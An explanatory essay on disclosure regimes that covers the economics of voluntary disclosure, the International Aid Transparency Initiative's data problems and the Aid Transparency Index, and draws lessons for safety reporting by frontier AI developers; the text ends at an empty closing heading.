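# Lessons from voluntary aid transparency standards for frontier AI safety disclosure

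## What a disclosure standard is and how its data can fail

A disclosure regime is a set of rules or promises under which organisations regularly publish or file specified information about themselves. Listed companies publish their accounts, factories declare the toxic chemicals they release, and food manufacturers print the fat content on the packet. Most regimes use a reporting standard, which is a common list of fields, definitions and formats that every report must follow. An organisation that releases data under such a standard is called a publisher.

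Regimes of this kind have spread from national regulation to international finance. Since 2003, resource-rich governments and the oil, gas and mining companies that pay them have published their receipts and payments under the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI). The International Aid Transparency Initiative (IATI), which began in 2008, does something similar for aid donors' spending. Governments and international bodies now want comparable reports from frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Researchers have had time to see where the aid and mining data went wrong, and the AI regimes are new enough that they can still be changed.

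### From record to response

Before disclosure can change anything, people have to record the information, report it, put it in a common format, publish it, check it, use it and act on it. Data can fail at any of these steps, and American disclosure programs from the 1980s to the 2000s include well-documented cases.

Several American states published data on hospital performance to make hospitals safer. In *The Political Economy of Transparency*, Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004) judged these regimes ineffective, partly because hospitals cannot disclose errors that nobody noticed. Medical errors usually happen with few people present, and the patient, the nurse and even the doctor may be unaware of them. Where a record does exist, the organisation still has to report it faithfully. In 1986 Congress ordered manufacturers to declare how many pounds of each toxic chemical every factory released.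 Declared releases fell substantially over the next decade, but some of the decline came from changes in firms' estimating techniques or definitions rather than from lower releases.

A disclosure regime for workplace chemicals failed to produce a common format. From 1983, American employers had to post data sheets wherever workers handled hazardous substances, but regulators largely let employers and manufacturers decide what to include. The sheets varied widely in detail and vocabulary, and workers could not use them to compare the size of two risks. Workers understood only about 60% of the information in them.

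Data can also go unpublished or be poorly checked. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of disclosure, describes a study of health maintenance organisations, a type of American health insurer. Only half of them disclosed their quality through the national accrediting committee, and some that submitted data told the committee not to publish it under their names. The review also covers TRUSTe, a company that certified websites as trustworthy without much verification. Certified sites were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as uncertified ones.

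Even good data may go unused. Few patients knew of the hospital report cards or used them to choose a hospital; most kept relying on their doctors, friends and family. People can also use data without being able to change much. A 1988 law requires large American employers to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. Unions and towns receive the notice, but it may come too late to influence the decision, and Fung and colleagues found few documented cases of an employer changing its plans.

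These failures involve four qualities of data, and a regime can have some without the others. Coverage is the share of the relevant organisations, activities or money that the published data include. Comparability means that a field has the same meaning in different publishers' reports. Timeliness means that the data arrive while someone can still use them, and accuracy means that they are true. The chemical data sheets applied to some three million workplaces but were hardly comparable. Nutrition labels were comparable by design, but in 2004 the labelling rules still left out restaurant, fast and deli food, which made up about half of Americans' spending on food. The energy company Enron filed its earnings every quarter in the required form, but it had manipulated them.

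Gaps in coverage can also worsen performance on whatever goes unreported. After the US government began publishing some of the quality measures it collected on nursing homes, the published measures did not improve significantly and the unpublished ones got worse. Dranove and Jin interpret this as homes shifting effort from the unpublished measures to the published ones.

### When disclosure changes behaviour

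Fung and colleagues call the last part of this sequence the action cycle. A regime makes new information available to users, and some of them notice it, work out what it means for them and change what they do. The disclosing organisation then has to notice that change, judge what it means for its own goals, and respond. If either side fails to react, the organisation carries on as before.

On this account, the information has to become part of how users routinely make decisions, and users' reactions have to become part of how managers do. Much the same conditions apply to both groups. What they receive must be useful for their own goals, fit the time, place and form in which they already make decisions, and be understandable. The reactions must also serve the policy's purpose. Many shoppers used nutrition labels to cut calories, while Congress had wanted them to avoid heart disease by eating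 less saturated fat. If the labels had only helped people cut calories, they would have had effects but would not have counted as effective. On the same account, the actual labels were moderately effective, since they also helped health-conscious shoppers eat better and led some food companies to introduce healthier versions of their products.

In mortgage lending, people acted on the disclosed data and banks responded. A 1975 law, which Congress strengthened in 1989, requires American banks to disclose their mortgage lending by race, gender, income and census tract. Advocacy groups used the figures to build public cases against particular banks and to bargain with them. Regulators also considered the figures when a bank applied to merge, which gave managers a commercial reason to care about them. Researchers observed that banks tended to improve their lending before applying. That makes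 it hard to say how much disclosure would have achieved without the regulators' power over mergers.

Home buyers and job seekers, the expected users of the toxic release figures, mostly ignored them, and researchers found no effect on house prices. Legislators and regulators did use the figures, and manufacturers promised drastic cuts in releases almost a year before the first figures came out because they expected a bad reaction. So the users who matter may be a small group of experts, and publishers may respond to a reaction before it happens.

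How disclosures reach people also matters. When a 1996 law led Massachusetts water suppliers to disclose contaminant levels, the larger utilities had to mail their reports to every customer. According to a study in Dranove and Jin's review, those utilities cut their total violations by 30–44%.

Fung and colleagues rated three of the eight American regimes they examined highly effective, three moderately effective and two ineffective. The ratings are their own readings of an uneven literature, and they picked mature, well-studied regimes, so the success rate is weak evidence about disclosure in general. In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) widened the set to eighteen American and international policies and concluded that the information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to its intended users.

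### Why voluntary disclosure is incomplete

There is a respectable argument that disclosure needs no law, because organisations will disclose everything voluntarily. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, illustrates it with a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. They can count the apples afterwards, so the seller may be vague but cannot lie. If the seller promises at least six apples on the label, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written seven. If there is no label, they assume that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to print the true number, however low it is.

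Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can withhold any data but cannot misreport it. A buyer who can detect that something is missing assumes the worst about it, so the salesman's best reply is to disclose everything.

With many publishers, disclosure starts with the best and spreads downwards, a process economists call unravelling. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and the audience assumes every silent publisher has the average quality of the silent group. If nobody discloses, the audience rates everyone at 50, so publishers above 50 gain by disclosing. The average of the silent group then drops to 25, so those between 25 and 50 disclose too. This continues until only the very worst publisher has nothing to gain by disclosing.

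Now let disclosure cost 10 points. A publisher of quality t who discloses ends up with t − 10. If everyone below t stays silent, silence earns the average of that group, which is t/2. The publisher at the threshold is indifferent between the two:

t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20.

A publisher of quality 30 gets 20 by disclosing and 10 by staying silent, so it discloses. One of quality 15 would get only 5 by disclosing, so it stays silent. A fifth of the publishers stay silent permanently, even though the audience is perfectly rational and suspicious. The quality threshold for disclosing is always twice the cost, so half of the publishers would stay silent at a cost of 25, and all of them would at a cost of 50. Coverage in this example is 80%, but the missing 20% are the worst publishers.

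The cost of disclosure can be that competitors gain useful information, rather than the expense of producing a report, which is often small. This is how the cost is usually interpreted in the accounting theorist Robert Verrecchia's 1983 model, in which a company manager discloses only above a threshold of this kind (Zhu 2015, *Discretionary Disclosure*, lecture slides).

The silence of a fifth of publishers does not mean they should be required to disclose. In the worked example, the average credit is 50 whether or not anyone discloses, yet four-fifths of the publishers each spend 10 points on disclosure. That spending only moves credit from bad publishers to good ones, unless the audience does something useful with what it learns. Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, went further and concluded that a free market produces more disclosure than is socially optimal, even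 where the information has more than private value. He added that his results seem to depend on special features of the model, above all the assumption that nobody can misrepresent anything.

That assumption is one of several that often fail. Some claims can't be checked. Grossman's own example is a doctor who advertises as the best ulcer doctor in the world. A bad doctor can say this as easily as a good one, so patients learn nothing from it.

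The audience may also fail to notice that information is missing, or judge the omission too favourably. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers were not suspicious enough unless they got repeated feedback. The same seems to happen in shops. Before the United States made labelling compulsory, many makers of fattier salad dressings left the fat content off the label, though printing it would have been cheap. Once they had to disclose it, the fattiest dressings lost a good deal of their sales, which suggests that shoppers had not been assuming the worst.

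Publishers also do not always know their own quality, which breaks the argument even when disclosure is free. Suppose half of the publishers in the example have never measured their quality and the audience cannot tell which half. A silent publisher may then be hiding something or may not know. Informed publishers disclose only if their quality is above the average for all silent publishers, which works out to about 41. Those below 41 can stay silent because the audience cannot distinguish them from publishers that do not know their quality.

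Too much information can have a similar result. Milgrom also showed that when a buyer can take in only a few of a salesman's many observations, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Firms in an industry may also share a reason to stay silent. All cigarette manufacturers, even those with less harmful brands, were reluctant to disclose long-term harm because the news would have put people off smoking altogether.

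### Voluntary, comply-or-explain and mandatory regimes

In a voluntary regime each organisation decides whether to take part, and the threshold applies in full. A comply-or-explain regime requires an organisation to follow each provision or publish its reasons for not doing so, as Britain's corporate governance code does for listed companies. This mainly makes non-disclosure visible, which helps when the audience is inattentive but does little about claims that nobody can check. In a mandatory regime the law requires disclosure, usually in a standard format.

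Whether a disclosure mandate is worthwhile depends on why some organisations don't disclose voluntarily. If cost is the only reason, a mandate makes them spend more on disclosure than the information is worth, as Jovanovic's model implies. If users of the information are inattentive or naive, Dranove and Jin find considerable theoretical support for a mandate, though it often reduces profits. Mandates can also discourage useful activity. A drug company that must publish every finding on side effects may run fewer studies, and surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania appear to have avoided the sickest heart patients once the states published death rates. A mandate also brings in the publishers with the most to hide, so the main weakness of the data shifts from coverage to accuracy.

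Governments and international bodies now ask frontier developers, through both voluntary and mandatory schemes, to describe their safety practices, report incidents in which a system caused harm or nearly did, and declare training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers share details of training runs only with governments, but share risk assessments, incidents and safeguards with other developers and independent experts as well. At the time, much of the reporting rested on promises that leading companies had made to the American and British governments. President Biden had also ordered developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European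 Union's AI Act and a 2025 California law made part of this reporting mandatory, while the G7's Hiroshima framework, which the OECD runs, collects answers to a voluntary questionnaire.

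## The International Aid Transparency Initiative: data published but little used

Governments that receive aid often do not know how much is coming. Donors spend through their own offices, UN agencies, charities and contractors, and much of the money never passes through the recipient's treasury. IATI, which began in 2008, was meant to fix this. Donors would publish their spending and plans in a common format. Finance ministries would use the data to plan budgets, and charities and journalists would use them to check how the money was spent. Recipient governments were central to the idea, as Ntawiha and Zellmann (2017) explain in *Reaching the potential of IATI data*, a review for the research organisation Development Initiatives.

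Britain's aid ministry published the first files in 2011. About 500 organisations were publishing by the start of 2017, and IATI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 1,754 by the end of 2025. Their files describe 921,464 activities and $3.9 trillion of spending.

IATI's members fund it and elect its Governing Board. The UN Development Programme hosts the secretariat, another UN body handles operations and finances, and Open Data Services, a technology partner, maintains the software. Taking part is voluntary, and IATI does not audit what organisations publish.

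### How a record works

Organisations publish their own files and post links to them on a central list, the IATI Registry. The files are in XML, a text format that labels each piece of information so that a computer can read it. The Datastore service gathers the linked files so that people can search them, and the d-portal website displays them.

A publisher produces two kinds of file. The organisation file describes the organisation as a whole. The one from the World Food Programme (2026) opens with the agency's identifier, XM-DAC-41140, and its name in English, French, Spanish and Arabic, followed by its total budget for 2025. The identifier lets a computer match records about the same agency, which it cannot do reliably from names such as "WFP" and "Programme Alimentaire Mondial".

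The activity files hold one record per activity, which may be a project, a training course, a cash transfer or a contribution to an international body. IATI's *Reporting Org*, an undated dashboard page, counts the fields in all 56,577 records from the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the world's largest bilateral aid agency until it closed in 2025. Every record has its own identifier, a title, a description, dates and a status. Each names the organisation that funds the activity, the one accountable for it, the one that manages it and the one that does the work. Each also lists the activity's transactions, with the date, amount, sector and receiver. A reader can learn, for example, that USAID paid a named contractor a certain sum on a certain day for water supply in Zambia.

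The standard also has fields for planned budgets, locations within a country, results, and links to documents such as evaluations. Of USAID's records, 664 include budgets, 463 include locations, and none include results or document links. All 208 of the agency's files still pass IATI's automatic format check because those fields are optional.

### Better spending data, little else

The consultancy Oxford Policy Management evaluated the whole effort for the US-based Hewlett Foundation, which had funded much of the work on aid transparency. *Evaluating aid transparency* (Glennie, Culver and colleagues, 2021) draws on about fifty interviews, a document review, and case studies of Ghana and Tanzania conducted remotely because of the pandemic. The evaluators found some interviewees by asking earlier ones for names, and they warn that two countries cannot represent all recipients.

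They found the biggest improvement in data on who spends how much and where. Most donor agencies now publish to IATI, and the data come out sooner than those in the OECD's older Creditor Reporting System, where staff check the figures for a year or more before release. Chinese aid and most private giving remained hard to track.

IATI's data are still often late. It asks organisations to update at least quarterly, but an independent evaluation in 2025 found that only 13.8% of publishers did so, against a target of 70%. That figure gives a small charity the same weight as a large donor. IATI (2026) found that only 53 publishers updated monthly or more often, but they accounted for 52% of all activities. Large donors' data are therefore fresher than the 13.8% figure suggests, though a ministry that wants data on every activity in its country will still find gaps. IATI (2026) also found that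 many publishers put a new date on every record whenever they upload a file, so the field meant to show when a record last changed is often wrong.

Data on future spending are weaker. Glennie and colleagues cite a 2018 survey in which an international partnership on aid found that governments could see only 56% of the money they expected three years ahead. At a 2025 workshop for francophone West African governments, every participant rated budgets for the coming year as essential or important, and more than two-thirds wanted monthly updates.

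Hardly any donors published useful information on results. Davis (2017), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Using IATI Results Data*, describes a trial at a conference in Washington. She and her colleagues printed project pages from d-portal and asked participants what had succeeded, what had failed, and what others could copy or should avoid. Some figures lacked dates, and some lacked units, so "50" could have been a percentage or a sum of money. Participants learned more from the written evaluations attached to some projects than from the indicators, but they could not find a lesson to apply elsewhere. The exercise was informal, but it tested one of the main purposes of results data, which is to help people learn from others' projects.

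The most direct evidence on whether governments could use the spending data comes from Development Gateway, a non-profit organisation that works on government aid-tracking systems. Around 2015, with the French foreign ministry, it tried to bring IATI data into the systems of five African countries. Its staff first compared the largest donors' IATI files with the governments' own records, and Development Gateway's *IATI and Country Systems* gives the results. These are the gaps they found in two basic fields:

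| Country | Transaction dates missing | Activities with no sector |
|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso | 10–15% | 39% |
| Chad | 10–15% | 38% |
| Côte d'Ivoire | 10–15% | 15% |
| Madagascar | 23% | 15% |
| Senegal | 28% | 15% |

Donors' financial years often differ from the recipient's, so without a date an official cannot tell which national budget a payment belongs to. Donors published only annually in 48% of the country and publisher combinations, and only 52% included any forward-looking figures. Some activities covered several countries but had country percentages that did not add up to 100, so a government could not work out its own share. Locations within countries were mostly absent, except in the African Development Bank's data.

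Even so, IATI data sometimes added more than $100 million to the aid that a government's system recorded. Development Gateway went ahead with a smaller import, from five publishers per country.

### Who uses the data

Glennie and colleagues had planned to trace what happened after people used IATI data, but they found so few uses that they dropped the plan. They approached civil society groups for which the data seemed relevant and found none that used it. In the countries they studied, the people who knew of IATI were mostly the few officials who ran the government's aid database. Their conclusion rests on interviews because they could not get figures on visits and downloads, though they looked where use seemed most likely.

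Their finding fits the earlier review by Ntawiha and Zellmann, who found that donors mainly used IATI data to feed websites about their own work. There were at least twelve of these sites, aimed mainly at the public in the donors' own countries. The review found the least evidence for use of the data to hold donors to account. A Kenyan watchdog tried to monitor projects of the Global Fund, a large health donor, but the data lacked detail about the organisations carrying them out.

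Some governments, journalists, campaigners and researchers do use the data, however. Madagascar used IATI to find donors that had no office in the country and so never reported to it locally. Liberia's finance ministry downloaded the data, checked them with donors' local offices and used them to publish its own aid reports. *The International Aid Transparency Initiative* (2023), by Publish What You Fund, which campaigns for aid transparency, cites two other uses, a CNN investigation of funding in West Africa and a Nigerian campaign that monitors projects. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, draws on IATI for its public maps of aid to Southeast Asia and the Pacific, which covered nearly 170,000 projects in 2025.

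IATI's monitoring found that 19 recipient governments used the data systematically in 2023, exceeding its target of 14. This is hard to reconcile with the lack of use that Glennie and colleagues reported, but the two findings concern somewhat different people. A ministry's aid unit can gain a lot from a second source to check its records against, whereas a local charity has little use for files that seldom include detail below the national level, and may never have heard of them. The figure of 19 also depends on what counts as systematic use, and IATI was measuring itself against its own target. One sceptic told the evaluators that advocates cling to a few successful examples.

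Some people argue that IATI shouldn't be judged by how many people use its data, because taxpayers and recipients have a right to know how governments spend aid, and the benefits of openness are slow and indirect. Glennie and colleagues take this argument seriously, and several of their interviewees credited IATI with raising donors' standards of openness even where few people used the files. The argument is a good defence of publishing aid data, but a weaker defence of IATI's original promise that recipient countries would use the data to make aid work better.

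### Why the data fell short

The first problem is that donors could fill in the easy fields and leave out the rest. Glennie and colleagues learned that large donors found it cheap to convert their existing financial records to IATI's format, and treated the cost as part of normal administration. Finance departments already hold payment dates and amounts, but they are much less likely to hold a clinic's map coordinates or comparable data on its results. The threshold effect described in the last section seems to have applied field by field, with nearly every large donor joining but many leaving the costly fields blank.

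Older internal systems made this worse. USAID's entry on the IATI Registry refers readers to a 2015 plan listing the fields that its systems did not capture or that government policy kept out of IATI. According to the entry, USAID's budget figures came from the president's annual request to Congress and do not match one-to-one with the commitments and payments for the same year. Subtracting commitments or payments from the budget figures would therefore not measure underspending.

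Staff at donors' headquarters usually produced the data, with readers at home in mind. Parliaments and taxpayers in donor countries want to know what their governments spend abroad, so donors had a reason to keep publishing, but not much reason to ask what a district official in Tanzania needed. Donors' staff in recipient countries were often unaware of IATI. When their figures differed from headquarters', officials in the recipient government distrusted IATI and kept asking the donor's local office. After 2008 many recipient countries set up their own platforms for collecting aid data, but few donors used them, and donors' enthusiasm for IATI may have hurt some of them.

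Adding up the published data can also count the same money more than once. Suppose a government gives $10 million to a UN agency, which spends $4 million itself and passes $6 million to a charity. The charity spends $4 million and passes $2 million to a local partner, which spends it. If all four publish, their spending adds up to 10 + 10 + 6 + 2 = $28 million, though the government gave only $10 million. To remove the duplicates, a user has to match each payment with the receiver's record of the same money. That requires traceability, the ability to follow money from one organisation's data to the next, which works only if both sides use common identifiers.

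Many publishers, including some of the largest, do not give the identifiers needed to trace money from one organisation to the next. USAID's files contain 1.8 million references to receiving organisations, none with the organisation's identifier. About half of its activities include a field for the receiver's own project number, and 42% of its references to outside implementing organisations carry a valid code, so an analyst could, with effort, trace part of the money. Glennie and colleagues judged traceability across IATI non-existent. Any total of reported spending, including IATI's $3.9 trillion, may therefore count some money more than once.

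Finally, no one was responsible for making sure that errors were found and fixed. IATI leaves quality to each publisher, and a 2019 UNDP study cited by Glennie and colleagues found that 58% of publishers had no way to seek or receive feedback from users. The secretariat automatically checks the format of files, but acknowledged in 2026 that it had not found the capacity to follow up systematically on errors in their content.

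In January 2026, UNDP's Seoul Policy Centre returned to these problems in *Strengthening the IATI Data Value Chain*, which considers how well IATI supports decisions in UN agencies and among aid workers. The report recommends improving the data at the point where staff first enter them and making the tools easier to use, and it gives both priority over more sophisticated analysis. UNDP hosts IATI's secretariat, so this is partly an insider's view, but it agrees with what outsiders had been recommending for years.

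### What helped

Publishers seem to respond when someone points out their mistakes. Glennie and colleagues report that errors rarely recurred once someone had raised them with a donor, though they give no figures. In a small example from 2025, IATI put up an analysis that publishers could search for their own organisation. One publisher saw from it that it had left out organisations' names in 243 places, even where it had given the identifiers. It fixed the problem within a week, and the analysis, which updates daily, showed the correction.

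It also helps if the organisation that knows about an error can correct it. USAID began publishing jointly with other American agencies in 2013 and switched to its own files in 2017. According to Publish What You Fund's *US*, the change let USAID post data faster and make its own corrections.

The Netherlands and Britain went further and required the organisations they funded to publish to IATI. This brings in charities and contractors that might otherwise have stayed out, and it adds data on the next link in the funding chain. Ntawiha and Zellmann think the requirement works best where an IATI file replaces other reports to the funder. The organisation then has less paperwork and a reason to get the file right, because its funder will read it. The Dutch foreign ministry appeared to be the furthest along of the donors they looked at, using IATI data in its planning and in the reports it received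 and sent.

Some Dutch charities came to rely on the format themselves. Cordaid, one of the larger ones, made IATI its standard way of sharing project information internally and used the data for fundraising and planning programmes. Membership bodies for charities in both countries offered training and help, which probably mattered to organisations with no data staff. The evidence that conditions improved the data comes from interviews and a review of practitioners' reports, so it cannot separate the effect of the requirement from that of the help and of an unusually keen ministry. A funding condition also increases double counting, by adding publishers, unless each grantee gives the identifier of the grant it received.

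Recipient governments got the most from IATI when they connected it to systems they already used. Myanmar built its aid database around the IATI standard early on, so the data fed directly into daily work and talks with donors. In Bangladesh, the official in charge of the effort wanted donors to import their IATI data into the government's system instead of retyping the figures, which would have saved work on both sides. At the start of projects like these, staff must check each donor's data against the national records, and trials showed that this takes a lot of staff time.

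### When a publisher closes

Voluntary publishers can stop publishing at any time. President Trump paused American foreign aid soon after taking office in January 2025, and USAID, the largest bilateral donor agency, formally ceased to exist on 1 July, as Devex reported in its *Deep dive* (2025) on the future of American aid.

ForeignAssistance.gov, the public website with the government's aid figures, went offline on 31 January 2025 and came back on 3 February. Heiss (2025), in *ForeignAssistance dot gov emergency backup*, put the whole dataset online in case it vanished again. In March, USAID was still adding data for the last quarter of 2024. By 21 May, Publish What You Fund's *USAID* (2025) listed the agency's homepage, country strategies and library of project evaluations as gone. A non-profit organisation had by then restored more than 110,000 of the library's 200,000 documents.

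The spending data held up much better. A USAID file with 5,065 activities on the IATI Registry is marked as updated on 19 November 2025, more than four months after the agency closed. The State Department's own files include some activities under USAID's identifier, which suggests that it has taken over at least part of USAID's reporting. In December 2025, Tamonan (2025), a journalist at Devex, could still use ForeignAssistance.gov to calculate that the United States had disbursed $32.5 billion of aid that year.

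The difference between payment data and evaluations comes partly from IATI's design. An IATI file contains the payment data itself, so anyone who downloads the file has a full copy, and American spending figures also went to the OECD's database. For evaluations, the file contains only a link to a page on the publisher's website, so a copy of the file is no help if the website closes. Links also break on websites that stay open. In IATI's 2025 analysis of some 442,000 document links from 929 organisations, its software could open only 57% of the documents, partly because websites blocked it.

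American law did not protect the documents. Acts of Congress in 2016 and 2018 require agencies to make aid data public, but officials removed important datasets anyway, according to Publish What You Fund's *Why US foreign assistance data must stay public* (2025). Testimony in Brookings' *Advancing aid transparency* called for the government to restore the evaluation library, the results data and the working document links in IATI. In April 2026 the State Department released some data on HIV programmes, but most other global health results were still inaccessible, according to Think Global Health's *Restoring the Lost Records of U.S. Global Health*. In July, AidData, a research group at an American university, published its own archive of 25 years of USAID evaluations, which Custer, Burgess and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Before reimagining development data, remember what we've learned*.

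The closure also led to one of the best examples of a government using IATI data quickly. Without waiting for donors to report their cuts, Sierra Leone's finance ministry used past and forward-looking IATI data to estimate that the country might lose about $22.7 million a year in USAID-supported programmes. The government raised health's share of the national budget from 7% in 2024 to 9% in 2025, partly to protect front-line services. This account comes from the ministry's presentation at an IATI event, so it may overstate how much the data contributed.

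The surviving spending figures may be less reliable for USAID's last year. The USAID Office of Inspector General's *Audit of USAID's Financial Statements for Fiscal Year 2025* (January 2026) could not give an opinion on the accounts because the records were inadequate. IATI's format check would not detect this kind of problem.

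## The Aid Transparency Index: outside scoring of what donors publish

IATI does not audit its publishers, but anyone can download and examine their files. Publish What You Fund has done this for the largest aid organisations since 2011. It scores each one out of 100 and ranks them in the Aid Transparency Index, which has recently come out every two years. Researchers now score AI developers in a similar way.

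Donors did not choose whether to be in the index, at least until 2026. Publish What You Fund picked 50 organisations for the 2024 edition, mainly by their size, public ownership and influence on aid policy, and did not require them to publish to IATI. This weakens the incentive to stay silent, because a large donor that publishes nothing to IATI still gets a low score under its own name, whereas in the economists' model of voluntary disclosure a bad publisher can stay silent and get the average credit of the silent group. China's aid agency came last in 2024.

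### How the scoring works

The score combines 35 indicators covering an organisation's plans and policies, its budgets and payments, basic facts about each project such as its location, links to other organisations' data, and performance (objectives, results and evaluations). Only current data count, so a project must have been active in the previous 12 months.

Scoring starts when a program called the Aid Transparency Tracker downloads each organisation's IATI files and runs automated tests on 33 of the 35 indicators. The other two are the strength of the freedom of information rules that apply to the organisation and the quality of its data portal.

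Staff check what a computer can't, such as whether a link labelled "evaluation" leads to an evaluation. They read five documents from each organisation, including its annual report and its audit. For each of 12 more indicators, they draw 12 random examples and judge whether each is what it should be. If fewer than six pass, the organisation loses all its points for IATI data on that indicator.

Publish What You Fund admits that a sample of 12, sometimes from more than 1,000 projects, leaves a wide margin of error, and says it set the pass mark low for this reason. If 40% of a donor's evaluations are good enough, a random 12 will include the six needed to pass about a third of the time. If 60% are good enough, the donor will still fail about one time in six. A donor near the pass mark can therefore gain or lose all the points for evaluations by chance, and small differences in the ranking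 mean little.

Where the IATI data are missing or fail the tests, researchers look at the organisation's own website. They take the country that receives most of its aid, pick at least five projects there, and check whether the information is published for all of them.

Volunteer outside experts, roughly one for each organisation or country, then review the findings. They can dispute a finding or submit evidence that the researchers missed. Publish What You Fund makes the final decision.

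Organisations see their first scores in private, with comments on each indicator, and have a few months to improve their data before the researchers collect it again. Only the second score counts. An organisation with 80 points or more is rated "very good", and the lower bands, each 20 points wide, are "good", "fair", "poor" and "very poor".

### Scores rise during the assessment and fall afterwards

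*Aid Transparency Index 2024* (Tilley and Jenkins, 2024) reported an average score of 64.4, up from 61.8 in 2022 and the highest so far. It rated twelve organisations "very good", also a record, and only two "very poor". Devex's *Aid Transparency Index finds a worrying U-turn* reported that scores had fallen slightly overall in 2022, the first edition without an improvement, and suggested that the pandemic had stretched donors' staff.

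Donors also published data more often. Of the 50 organisations, 37 published monthly in 2024, up from 30 in 2022, and 34 published payment data no more than a month old.

The average rose by 6.0 points between the first and second rounds of the 2024 assessment, so the first-round average must have been about 58.4, which is 3.4 points below the final average of 2022. Tilley and Jenkins describe the same pattern in earlier editions, with quality slipping between assessments and recovering during them. Part of the 2024 dip probably came from tougher marking, since the researchers had added tests that few donors had prepared for. But some donors also seem to tidy their data when they know an assessment is coming.

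Publish What You Fund has tried to make it harder for donors to neglect their files for a year and then catch up. Its test of how often donors publish used to cover 12 months, but for the 2026 edition it covers 24, from April 2024 to March 2026.

The effect of a single new test is the clearest evidence that scoring changes what donors publish. In 2024 the researchers began checking whether donors named the organisation that received each payment. Ten organisations, including USAID, the UN Development Programme and the African Development Bank, scored zero on this test in the first round and between 55% and 100% of the available points in the second. It is hard to think of another reason for ten organisations to add the same field within a few months. They must have already had the information or been able to get it quickly, so cost was probably not why they had left it out.

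The gain for traceability was smaller than it appears from the scores. The sampling for this test accepts a name in place of an identifier, so USAID could do well on it even though its files contained no identifiers for receiving organisations. Organisations do what a test rewards, so its exact wording matters. A separate test covers identifiers for the organisations that take part in a project. Ten organisations used standard identifiers there for the first time in 2024, and 17 increased the number they used.

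### Where scores stayed low

Performance data have improved with every edition but are still the weakest part of the index. In 2024, 72% of organisations published at least some good data on their objectives, a third published good, up-to-date results, and just over a quarter published evaluations. Most donors still did not earn the points available for performance data, even though Publish What You Fund gives these indicators a high weight. A donor has to carry out an evaluation before it can publish one, whereas adding a receiver's name to a payment may take only one change to a database.

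Some development banks lend both to governments and to private companies, and Publish What You Fund scored the two kinds of lending separately. Lending to companies generally scored lower because the contracts tend to have broader confidentiality clauses. The researchers adjust some criteria for different types of business but make no allowance for confidential contracts. Tilley and Jenkins say that greater confidentiality makes these organisations less transparent and that their scores should reflect this.

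But confidentiality did not explain all of the gap. IDB Invest, which lends to companies in Latin America and the Caribbean, raised its score by 23.6 points in two years, to 57.7, largely by publishing standard details of its projects, financial commitments and future budgets. Its contracts evidently did not prevent this.

Some low scores were temporary. Spain's aid agency and Australia's foreign ministry were replacing their systems or policies, and neither published any data on its 2023 projects. Spain ranked next to last and Australia lost 14.7 points. Germany's foreign ministry also lost points during a system upgrade. Because the index covers one period every two years, it can make a donor that is upgrading its systems look like one that has given up on transparency. Still, people who needed the data in those months had to do without them.

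### Britain's public target

Britain's foreign ministry, which has run the country's aid since 2020, was one of the most improved organisations in the 2024 index. Its score rose 11 points to 82.9, which moved it from "good" to "very good". The Independent Commission for Aid Impact, the official watchdog for British aid, had recommended that the ministry aim for "very good". The government then wrote the target into its open-government plan and a 2023 policy paper on international development. The ministry published more country budgets, strategies, project reviews and evaluations.

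Tilley and Jenkins think the target helped, which is plausible because it turned a general promise to be open into a result that Parliament and the watchdog could check on a known date. An outside body would also decide whether the ministry had met it. But we can't tell from one case how much of the gain came from the target. The European Commission's department for international partnerships gained 10.5 points over the same two years and finished with the same score. It credited support from political leaders and senior managers, the enthusiasm of its staff, and its own aim of publishing reviews and evaluations for the first time.

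### Did the index cause the improvement?

Scores could have risen without the index, because many governments, including the Obama administration, were adopting open-data policies around the time Publish What You Fund started scoring. In *A Race to the Top?*, Honig and Weaver (2019) tried to separate the effect of the index from this trend.

The researchers compiled data on donors from 2006 to 2013 and compared each one's transparency before and after Publish What You Fund began to score it. The index had no scores for the earlier years, so they built a separate measure. This also made the test fairer, because a donor can raise its index score by learning what the index checks, and a separate measure is less likely to pick that up.

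A before-and-after comparison can overstate the index's effect, because other things may have made donors more open over the same years. Differences between agencies are more informative, since a general move towards openness should have affected most of them.

Agencies responded to the index in very different ways. Among agencies whose main job is aid, those independent of the rest of government responded more strongly, but independence made no such difference among organisations that give aid alongside other work. A general trend does not readily explain this pattern.

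The pattern makes sense if the people who respond to a ranking are aid professionals who care about their standing with colleagues elsewhere and have enough freedom from the rest of government to act on it. A foreign ministry has many other priorities.

Honig and Weaver also drew on more than 150 interviews, which support this explanation. They concluded that the index worked mainly through senior officials and staff, who absorbed professional norms, learned from other agencies and felt pressure from their peers. Public anger played little part. The toxic release figures in the United States had also worked through a small group of experts. An index can apparently change what organisations publish even if few members of the public read it, as long as the people who run those organisations do.

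The finding about independent agencies calls for some caution. When researchers divide agencies into groups, a strong effect in one group can arise by chance, and the data end in 2013, only two years after the first index. Honig and Weaver published an erratum, but it corrected mislabelled figures and model numbers and did not change the results.

Weaver also had a connection with the index. In *The promise* (Weaver, 2020), a blog post that Publish What You Fund ran at the launch of the index's 2020 edition, she says she had recently served as one of its external reviewers. She concludes that the index works, which is a broader claim than the paper's account of the conditions under which it influences donors. The paper went through peer review, so the connection is more a reason to be careful with the blog post than with the paper.

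### What the score does not measure

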